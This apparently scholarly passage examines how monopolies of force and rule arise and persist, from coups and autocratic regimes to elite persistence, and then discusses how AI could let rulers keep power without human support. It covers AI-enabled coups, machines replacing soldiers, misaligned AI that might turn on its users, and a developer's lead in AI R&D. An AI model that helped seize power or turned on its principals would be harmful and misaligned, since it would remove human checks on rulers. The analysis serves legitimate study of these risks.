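The gangs' caution in rich neighbourhoods has a parallel among states. In the two decades after the Cold War, no military alliance formed against the United States, although it was by far the strongest power. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that his country's entire foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power, but France remained an American ally. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, whose views the contributors to *World Out of Balance* (2011) debate, argue that the American lead was so large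 that other states had too much to lose by opposing it. France evidently had not come to prefer American dominance, so this looks like submission by calculation. Alternatively, states an ocean away from the United States may have felt less threatened by it than they would have by an equally strong neighbour.

Distance protects faraway rivals from attack by a leading state, but it also gives them less reason to help that state's neighbours. Kaufman and colleagues expect the neighbours to resist most, because they have most to fear and can fight on their own ground, while distant states have to pay to send an army. A leading state that conquers outwards from its base, as Qin did, may therefore never face all its rivals at once.

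It also matters whether the winner can use what it takes. In farming societies, wealth and power came directly from land, which nobody can hide, so each conquest helped pay for the next. A coltan mine near an airstrip offers similar rewards on a small scale. To collect much from gold, an armed group must first keep track of villagers and run a permit office, which makes quick expansion less attractive.

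Offering rivals a deal to give up can lead new ones to form. In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues studied what happened when the Congolese state moved against rebels who had been taxing villages. Where a military operation stopped the rebels from collecting taxes, they plundered the people they had been taxing. Where the state negotiated, the rebels did not turn to plunder, but Henn and colleagues found that the state lost legitimacy and new rebel groups emerged. Some founders of these groups may have concluded that taking up arms would get them an offer too.

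## How long monopolies of power last and what ends them

How long a monopoly of power seems to last depends on whether one follows the ruler, the ruling group or the state. When assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from his inner circle, took over and the regime carried on. Protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, and clerics set up a new dictatorship. In Tunisia, protests drove out Zine Ben Ali in 2011, and some of his former supporters helped to bring in democracy. The regime fell in both Iran and Tunisia, but in all three countries somebody was soon in command of the army and police.

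### Rulers, regimes and states

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) tracks the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group its leaders come from and who can influence them. When one general deposes another, only the leader changes if the same circle of officers stays in power, but the regime changes too if the new leader replaces them with officers from a different ethnic group.

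| What lasts | Typical length |
|---|---:|
| One autocratic leader, until someone removes him | 7 years (average) |
| One autocratic regime | 14 years (median) |
| Unbroken autocracy, under one regime or several | 23–28 years (median) |

Of every 100 changes of leader in autocracies, about 55 left the regime in place and 45 ended it. Fewer than 25 brought democracy, because more than half of the fallen regimes gave way to another autocracy. Monarchies lasted longer than juntas whose officers could restrain their leader. Leaving aside natural deaths and foreign invasions, about 5 per cent of ruling monarchs lost their thrones each year, and 2 per cent of monarchies ended. In the juntas, 16 to 20 per cent of leaders lost power each year, and 13 per cent of regimes ended. If those rates held steady, half of these juntas would be gone in five years, and half of the monarchies in 34.

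States usually last longer than any of these. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted 66 states that lost their independence after 1816, 50 of them violently. Very few of the violent cases came after 1945. Conquest generally doesn't end the monopoly of force in a territory, because the conqueror takes it over. Less often, the monopoly breaks up and nobody takes it over, as happened in Somalia in 1991.

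But a state can collapse along with its rulers. Of the 16 communist countries that existed in 1988, five ceased to exist within a few years, and one, Afghanistan, fell to rival warlords. The state survived in the other ten. Geddes and colleagues found that five of those democratized and five kept their communist-led regimes. The 16 countries were an unusual group, and several were federations that could split along existing borders.

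A monopoly of force thus lasts much longer than a monopoly of rule. But duration alone doesn't show that it is sticky, because the state may still have the advantage that created the monopoly, and tables of durations don't record whether it does.

### Why about half of all coups succeed

Most autocrats who lose power by force lose it to people who already command part of the state's army. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik found that 303 autocrats were removed by opponents through unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, about two-thirds of them in coups and only about a tenth in popular uprisings.

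Attempted coups fail about as often as they succeed. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, cites Colpus, a dataset on coups in which about half of all attempts since 1946 failed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 41 per cent.

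*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) explains why a coup success rate of about half doesn't show that a typical ruler is only about as strong as the people plotting against him. Plotters choose when to move, and they wait until their chance of success justifies the risk. Suppose they value taking power at 10 and being caught at −10. They will move as soon as they think their chance is above 50 per cent. If the ruler then doubles his guard, and their chance on an ordinary night falls to 20 per cent, they wait for a better night, such as one when he is abroad and the guards haven't been paid. There will be fewer coups, but those that take place will still succeed about half the time.

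The success rate therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept, and how rarely they try indicates how secure the ruler is. If the plotters' loss from being caught were 30 instead of 10, they would wait for a 75 per cent chance of success. Capozza adds that the rate has barely moved while the number of attempts has collapsed, as we would expect if rulers had become safer and plotters were as cautious as before.

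### Strong rulers and weak states

A ruler who survives a coup often becomes more powerful. Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, measuring how far each dictator personally controlled appointments, the ruling party and the security forces. They compared dictators who had survived a coup with a weighted average of similar dictators who hadn't faced a coup. Personal control tended to rise quickly after a failed coup. It did not rise in this way after failed assassinations or the outbreak of civil wars, probably because rulers don't learn from these events which of their own colleagues are disloyal.

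Muammar Gaddafi's career in Libya followed this pattern. He took power in 1969 with a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 he had given up his administrative duties and seemed to be losing influence. In 1975 some council members joined a failed coup against him. He cut the council to five members, abolished it two years later and began filling the security forces with men from his own tribe. After further coup attempts he built up separate armed units to watch the army, one of them under his son.

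This is good evidence for steps 3 and 4 of the argument, at the level of rule. Gaddafi's lead allowed him to suppress opposition, which increased that lead. He ruled for 42 years, but few personal dictatorships last nearly that long. In data from Geddes and colleagues, military and personalist regimes lasted a median of only eight years. More than 80 per cent of personalist regimes ended through a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion, and 69 per cent of their leaders were exiled, imprisoned or killed. The share of leaders who met one of these fates was 37 per cent in dominant-party regimes, where a fallen leader more often has colleagues who will protect him. A personal dictator therefore has good reason to fight to the end, as Gaddafi did in 2011.

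Gaddafi's efforts to protect himself also weakened the state. An army that a dictator has divided into rival units is less able to overthrow him, but it may not hold together after he falls. Gaddafi's monopoly of rule was so complete that the monopoly of force depended on him. When rebels killed him, no institution could take over the whole country, and Libya split between militias and rival governments.

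Niger may be moving in the same direction. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard, overthrew an elected president in 2023 and blamed him for failing to contain jihadist insurgents. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Tchiani has since dissolved the political parties, extended his rule to at least 2030 and given sensitive posts to officers with personal ties to him. As he consolidated power, the state's control of the country weakened, and the insurgents extended their attacks as far as the capital.

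On 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani in Niger's capital for several hours. The mutineers included men from the south-west, where insurgents had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reports that Russian forces intervened. Tchiani survived, and if the cross-country pattern holds, he will concentrate power further. This would protect him from his officers but would not address the war that turned his soldiers against him.

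The officers who bring a ruler to power can also remove him. In Madagascar, an army unit called CAPSAT helped Andry Rajoelina become president in 2009, then overthrew him in October 2025 after weeks of protests. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*, people who rise through a coup often fall through one. The German broadcaster DW counted eight African countries under military rule in December 2025. Officers in these countries have seen a coup work, which makes their current leaders less secure.

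### Elites who lost their armies

A group can also lose control of force but keep much of what it gained from it. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) modelled how this could happen. They distinguished formal power, which comes from political institutions such as the right to vote, from informal power, which a group can buy through lobbying, bribery or hired gunmen. When a country becomes a democracy, its citizens gain formal power, which gives the old elite a reason to buy more informal power.

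Suppose a few landowners under a dictatorship held 30 units of informal power and stopped there because another unit would have cost more than it was worth to them. Citizens then win the vote, which is worth 10 units and cuts the landowners' advantage to 20. Another unit is now worth buying, and the landowners keep buying until they have 40. They then get their way exactly as often as before, though they pay more for it. Acemoglu and Robinson called the result a captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic institutions still favour the elite.

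The landowners can make up the whole loss only if each unit of informal power costs the same as the last. If the price rises as they buy more, or if they run out of money, they will make up only part of it. Their small number also matters because, as Olson argued, small groups organise more easily than large ones. The model therefore explains how a group can convert one advantage into another. It doesn't describe a monopoly that survives without any advantage, because the landowners still have their land and their small numbers.

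In China's revolution, the elite lost those as well. Around 1950 the Communist Party confiscated the property of landlords and rich peasants, and during the Cultural Revolution it closed schools and discriminated against the children of these families. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) used local archives and modern surveys to follow the families. The party largely eliminated their economic advantage for a generation. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16 per cent more than other people of their generation and have completed over 11 per cent more years of schooling. They are also more likely to believe that hard work leads to success. The paper concludes that the families passed on skills and values, and that ties between relatives survived.

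American slaveholders often held most of their wealth in enslaved people, and they lost it when the Civil War ended slavery. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) compared white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. Those that had owned more were much poorer by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons completely by 1940. Marriage and connections with other prominent families seem to have helped them more than inherited skills did.

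Both studies support the idea that an advantage can outlast its cause. They also fit North's point that people invest in whatever an existing order rewards, since some of those investments, such as education and good connections, remain useful under the next order. But the families that kept their advantage had lost control of force. China's Communist Party had as complete a monopoly of rule as any government of its time, and it set out to destroy the old elite's position. The landlords' grandchildren still had a lead, which they should not have had if power settled wherever force was.

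The Chinese case gives clearer evidence than the American one. In the American South, white landowners and their allies regained control of state governments in the 1870s, partly through violence, and later took the vote from most Black citizens. The slaveholders' sons therefore recovered under governments that were on their side. The equally rich households they were compared with had also been on the losing side of the war, so the comparison leaves out the effect of losing it. In China, nobody gave the landlords' families their power back. However, their lead is a modest 16 per cent in income, which does not give them control of armed force.

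### Losing office while the army obeys

In democracies, the monopoly of force stays in place, but the people who command it leave when they lose an election. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. Transferring power this way is fairly recent. In *Why Bother with Elections?* (2018), he counted 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups between 1788 and 2008.

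Peaceful transfers of power through elections are the main counterexample to the claim that a monopoly of force leads to a monopoly of rule. Przeworski argues that the losers of an election obey when they expect another chance to win.

Suppose that a term in office is worth 10 to a party and a term in opposition is worth 4. A party that has just lost, but expects to win half of all future elections, can expect an average of 7 a term. If it rebels, it has an even chance of ruling permanently (10 a term) or of seeing its leaders jailed (0), which averages 5, so it accepts defeat. But if the winners rig the rules so that it will win only one election in ten, accepting defeat averages just 4.6 a term and rebellion looks better. Even under fair rules, the party would rebel if it had enough friends in the army to win a fight 80 per cent of the time, since rebellion would then average 8 a term.

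Alternation therefore depends on soldiers obeying the office rather than the party that holds it, as in Weber's account of legal authority. Where they do, a strong monopoly of force makes alternation easier, because the state can protect a defeated leader from his enemies. Geddes and colleagues found that leaders of party-based autocracies escaped exile, prison and death 80 per cent of the time if democracy followed, compared with 36 per cent if another autocracy did. Some of this gap may arise because leaders who can negotiate safe terms are more willing to allow democracy.

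Prosperity also seems to help democracies survive. Przeworski and Limongi (1997) found in *Modernization* that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. In a rich country, the losers of an election still live well and have more to lose by fighting. Thailand became an exception in 2006, when its army overthrew the government.

Where parties alternate in office, voters can remove the people who command the army, even if an elite keeps a great deal of power by buying influence from one elected government after another. A defender of the five-step argument could still call alternation superficial because the same social class stays in charge whichever party wins, as in the captured democracies of Acemoglu and Robinson. But that reply changes the subject of the argument from control of force to political influence.

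### The balance between democracies and autocracies

Elected leaders can also try to stop the alternation that brought them to office. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which scores countries with the help of thousands of experts, follows such attempts. A country counts as "autocratizing" once a run of small annual declines adds up to more than a tenth of the full scale. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these figures:

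| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Countries autocratizing | 12 | 44 |
| Countries democratizing | 27 | 18 |
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |

By the end of 2025 there were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. The United States was no longer classified as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, mainly because Congress and the courts constrained the president less. Its scores for elections had hardly changed. Media censorship was the most common tactic among the 44 governments that were becoming more autocratic, and 32 of them used it. Censorship resembles step 3 of the argument without the violence. It also makes it harder for people to learn that a ruler has become unpopular, which matters if many people support whoever they expect to win.

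Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. This 54 per cent share is not the probability that a declining democracy will break down, because countries leave the list when their decline stops. The list therefore omits Mauritius, where an election in 2024 reversed the trend, and South Korea, where the president's attempt to impose martial law failed that December. It also omits Russia and Türkiye, where the new autocracies have stabilised. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the last two years, so their outcome is not yet known.

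Some political scientists doubt that the decline is as broad as the scores imply. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked at indicators that don't depend on experts' judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts may have become more pessimistic, or rulers may have found subtler methods that these indicators miss. The rate at which incumbents lose elections is more direct evidence of whether rulers can be removed, while scores for censorship and the courts are better early warnings.

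Autocracies can also become democracies. Nord and colleagues report that 70 per cent of those that begin to democratize succeed. But one change of regime, in either direction, does not permanently settle who will rule. Tunisia became a democracy after Ben Ali fell, but it is an autocracy again after its elected president seized additional powers.

### The monopolies that left few records

Bienen and van de Walle found in *Of Time and Power* (1991) that the longer a leader had held power, the lower his risk of losing it. We would expect this from the five-step argument if early leads grow, but the same pattern can appear even when no ruler's position improves.

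Suppose 100 rulers take power in the same year. Half are fragile and have a 30 per cent risk of falling each year. The other half are secure and have a 5 per cent risk. Neither risk changes over time.

| Years since taking power | Fragile rulers left | Secure rulers left | Average risk in the next year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 8 | 39 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 30 | 6.1% |

The average risk falls by about two-thirds because the fragile rulers drop out. Studies that follow individual rulers over time, such as those on failed coups, are better evidence that having power helps a ruler gain more of it, because they compare the same ruler's position before and after an event.

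The problem is worse when the early failures are missing from the data. An earlier version of the data that Geddes and colleagues use left out every autocracy that had lasted less than three years, which would have made autocracy look more durable than it is. Nobody knows how many real coup plots failed either, because governments hide some of the plots they uncover and invent others to justify a purge. The regime data are also biased in the other direction, because they end in 2010, when some regimes, such as North Korea's, were still in power and had not yet reached their full length.

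Records from earlier periods mostly leave out the losers. The kings of France left a very large archive, but a warlord who controlled three villages for two summers probably left none. Sánchez de la Sierra's surveyors could avoid this problem in eastern Congo only because villagers still remembered armed groups that had come and gone. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Most of the 500 lost their monopoly of force, usually to a neighbour that was building a larger one, but someone who studied only the 25 might conclude that such a monopoly can last for centuries.

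## What changes if force needs fewer people

Rulers have always needed people to fight for them, run their offices and pay taxes, which is why other people's preferences matter to the five-step argument. A band of 60 fighters, for example, loses its lead over a band of 50 if 20 of its members go home. Some recent writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end rulers' dependence on people. If machines did the work of soldiers, officials and farmers, a ruler might keep his monopoly even if everybody openly despised him.

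### What rulers have needed people for

Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, those reasons would weaken. Elections might continue, but the government would have more to gain from pleasing the companies than from pleasing voters.

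In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument about elites in general. He argues that the industrial revolution caused so much upheaval that the advanced economies built welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. Owners of capital needed workers and also had reason to fear them. If output and military strength no longer depended on population size, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to pay a basic income to workers replaced by machines. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to plan for.

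In the earlier example of Olson's stationary bandit, the bandit did best by taking 30 sacks from a harvest of 90, and the farmer kept 60. Suppose machines could grow the same 90 sacks on the same land, and running them took 40 of those sacks. The bandit would get 50 sacks from the machines and only 30 from the farmer. He would no longer have a reason to keep the farmer, even if the farmer wanted him to stay as much as before.

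Rulers depend on soldiers, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on many people, which spreads power through society, and that these people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check throughout history. They consider AI systems that outperform top human experts and can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. In April 2025, they said this was far beyond what existed. Leaders could have such systems built to obey one person. Davidson and his co-authors expect strong pressure to make military systems follow the law instead, but they worry that this pressure will give way in a crisis or an arms race.

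The check could fail well before machines had replaced everyone. Suppose a chief has 60 guards and needs 40 of them to attack a village. If 25 refuse, he has only 35 and must call off the attack. If machines take over half of the guards' work, he needs only 10 of the 30 remaining guards, so he can attack even if 20 refuse. Once machines do the work of 40 guards, he can attack even if all of the other 20 refuse.

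### A monopoly that needs no supporters

A ruler with enough obedient machines wouldn't need the shifts of allegiance in the five-step argument, in which people bet on him, pretend to admire him and learn to want what he allows. People could still protest, but 80,000 Hours argues that if they have no labour to withhold and no force to match the regime's, "strikes and uprisings won't have any bite".

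In the expectations view, a ruler's main weakness is that his supporters may desert him because they expect others to. Machines that obeyed him whatever others did would remove that weakness. Davidson and colleagues add that he could replace even his closest allies, the people who carry out most coups, with machines. They also think AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely, so his death need not set off a contest to succeed him.

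Such a monopoly could last a very long time, but it would not be sticky, because the ruler would still have the advantage that created it. If his machines stopped working, he might have no loyal followers to keep him in power. The scenario therefore supports the claim that force can settle into a lasting monopoly, but not that this happens because people side with whoever holds it.

People's choices would still matter until the machines were in place. Somebody has to build them, buy them for the army and decide whose orders they follow, and those people can refuse. They also have a selfish reason to refuse. A ruler can promise his generals a share of power, but nobody will be able to hold him to the promise once he can replace them, the same commitment problem Fearon described between states. If the generals see this coming, they should resist while he still needs them. 80,000 Hours is somewhat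 hopeful because most of today's powerful people would lose out too, but it warns that very fast progress or deliberate secrecy could keep them from understanding what was happening.

The ruler would also have to trust his machines. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it doesn't reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of misalignment could deter people from using AI to seize power, because the AI might turn on them. The emperor Xuanzong faced the same risk with his general An Lushan, who rebelled against him. AI might then replace a ruler's dependence on many people with dependence on systems he doesn't fully understand.

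### How often one party holds nearly everything

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that any single AI system or unified group of them will come to dominate the world. He starts from the way wealth and power are usually divided among people, companies and countries. A few hold large shares and many hold small ones, but one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He argues that we should expect the same with AI unless we have specific evidence that it will be different.

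Barnett adds that war is wasteful and risky, so even a very strong AI system might do better by trading within a framework of law. If AI systems gradually got better at acting together, people would see power concentrating and could respond before it went too far. He expects people to keep legal rights and perhaps much of their property, because the laws would develop from today's. One reader objected that laws have often failed to restrain those strong enough to ignore them, citing the Roman general Sulla and Napoleon's coup of 18 Brumaire.

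Barnett's figures are good evidence against expecting a single ruler of the world, because no country has ever held 80 per cent of the world's military strength. They are hardly any evidence against a monopoly of force, or of rule, in each country, since most states hold far more than 80 per cent of the organised force within their own borders. His point about war is similarly limited, because a party that has nothing to offer and cannot resist may get very little from a bargain.

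### Whether capable agents still need threats

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment, expects dominance to become less important. His essay *Three Notions of “Power”* distinguishes dominance, which makes others back down, from bargaining power, which gets them to trade, and from the ability to get what one actually wants. The Ming emperor Zhu Di had envoys make a show of submission, but often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars, so its founders became rich while commanding hardly anyone. The king of France died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his family from the disease by deliberately infecting them with cowpox.

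Wentworth thinks dominance evolved as a simple way for animals that aren't very clever to avoid damaging fights. He expects more capable agents to coordinate in other ways, because a hierarchy is soon limited by how much the person at the top can attend to, whereas market prices carry information and incentives to everyone.

A commenter called tailcalled thought this was backwards. The commenter argued that dominance should stay crucial however intelligent the agents are, because defence, law, taxes and public spending all rest on it, but that knowing how to get things done should matter less as intelligence becomes cheap. The commenter expected a society of AI systems to need a monopoly of violence too.

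Wentworth answered that even if it did, the monopoly could be a single layer, a government that enforced property rights and contracts and left everything else to markets. tailcalled replied that a government more interested in dominance would overthrow such a government. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that autocracies fall behind market economies in industry and then in weapons.

Wentworth and tailcalled were partly using one word for different things. Wentworth meant an instinct to back down, while tailcalled meant the use of credible threats, which is force as defined here. Wentworth's single layer is itself a monopoly of force, so on that point his position is closer to tailcalled's than it first appears. They still disagree about whether the holder of that monopoly would leave everyone else alone. Wentworth's best reason for thinking so is that free markets make a state stronger, but markets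 have done this largely by drawing on the knowledge and effort of millions of people. If one AI system could do all that work, as tailcalled suggested, its owner might not need the market either.

### A few hands or many

In a debate published in 2026, Seth Herd and a writer called cousin_it discussed who should control AI that reliably follows orders and is far more capable than any human. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI, at least for now, or that it follow good values instead of orders. If it has to obey someone, cousin_it would spread it widely, while Herd would have as few people as possible control it.

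cousin_it argued from history that people fare worse as the gap in power between them and their rulers grows. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, although he was the same man in both places. The usual objection to sharing powerful AI is that one malicious person might use it to threaten the whole world. cousin_it replied that this is a moving target, because the world's defences improve along with the threats. A reader answered that this amounts to a bet that defence will win against every weapon anyone ever invents, when losing to just one could be enough.

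Herd made much the same objection. He argued that past balances of power held because rulers depended on the people they governed and because would-be oppressors had limited information and power. He thought very capable AI would remove those limits. Wide access to such AI would also be unstable, since anyone could use it to make better AI or new weapons, and the first to do so might take over. Preventing this would require watching everyone, which would give a few people enormous power.

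This is largely a dispute about decisiveness, m in the contest models. Many holders of AI can coexist if defence is easy enough to keep m low, but nobody knows whether it will be against weapons that don't exist yet, and the answer may vary by kind of weapon. cousin_it's own examples of defence include the police and the American intelligence agencies, with the "big guy" using a bigger AI to stop the small one. So even his world of widely shared AI seems to keep a monopoly of force, with ordinary people having just enough AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance.

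Herd also argued that the struggle for power, rather than power itself, corrupts people, and that a ruler with nothing left to fear would probably become kinder. He conceded that no ruler has ever been that secure, so his evidence is indirect. He put the risk of a truly horrible outcome at between 1 and 10 per cent. Even if people would probably live well under a permanent monopoly, as his argument implies, they would have no way to end it if he is wrong.

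### Is the leading developer pulling away?

AI companies also offer a current test of step 4, the claim that an early lead grows. 80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The first developer to start this loop might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

Some of the best evidence that such a loop has begun comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where it interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on released and unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

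The estimate is quite uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's main measurement, using an index that combines many tests, gave 1.9, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

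For the feedback loop, the cause of the speed-up matters as much as its size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

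Others read the same speed-up as one company catching up with another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the blogger observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through problems step by step. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times, perhaps because Anthropic was late to benefit from the new kind of training.

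METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, so this explanation could still account for at least the start of Anthropic's acceleration. It would be less convincing if Anthropic's pace kept rising. Either way, the leader has not always pulled further ahead, since OpenAI overtook its rivals in 2024 and Anthropic later overtook OpenAI.

### How closely the others follow

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that determine how it behaves. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models therefore shows how soon almost everyone gets abilities that only a few companies had. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives several estimates of this lag.

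| Published | What Epoch AI measured | Gap |
|---|---|---:|
| October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The last two rows measure narrower skills, so the table doesn't show a steadily widening gap. The UK's AI institute also estimated the gap in cybersecurity, at four to seven months according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3, then by far the largest open-weight model. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi-K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so the results probably overstate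 Kimi-K3's ability, but a model far behind the leaders would be unlikely to win a third of them.

These comparisons may understate the leaders' advantage. Companies use some of their best models internally before releasing them, or never release them, and outsiders can't include those models in a ranking. A downloaded model also needs chips, and someone with a thousand times as many chips can run far more copies. The published assessment lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Withholding information is much milder than the suppression in step 3, but it also protects a lead.

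A follower can also fall further behind in ability while staying the same number of months behind. Epoch AI put the four-month gap of early 2026 at 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Suppose a leader's AI keeps speeding up its research, so that it gains 8 points in four months, 16 in the next four and 32 in the four after that. A follower that makes the same gains four months later would be 8 points behind, then 16, then 32.

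| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 | 56 | 24 | 32 |

The follower is never more than four months behind, but the gap in ability quadruples. If the leader can use those four months to take its rivals' chips or customers, or to stop their research, it could make the lead permanent. Otherwise, the follower soon has everything the leader had. The public evidence gives little support to the claim that an early lead in AI grows into a monopoly, because rivals have followed within months and the lead has changed hands. But that evidence comes from a period when AI had only begun to speed up AI research.

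Close competition between developers would not restore rulers' dependence on people. Carvalho notes that how easily rivals can catch up affects how concentrated the AI industry becomes, but not whether elites and everyone else stop depending on each other. Several companies or governments could keep one another in check, like the oligarchs in Papazyan's model, without any of them needing many workers or soldiers. cousin_it expects the winners of such a contest to be those who spend least on ordinary people, since anything spent on them can't be used to compete. The kings Tilly describes also competed fiercely, but they needed their subjects' taxes and men for their wars, so they had to grant rights where people resisted.
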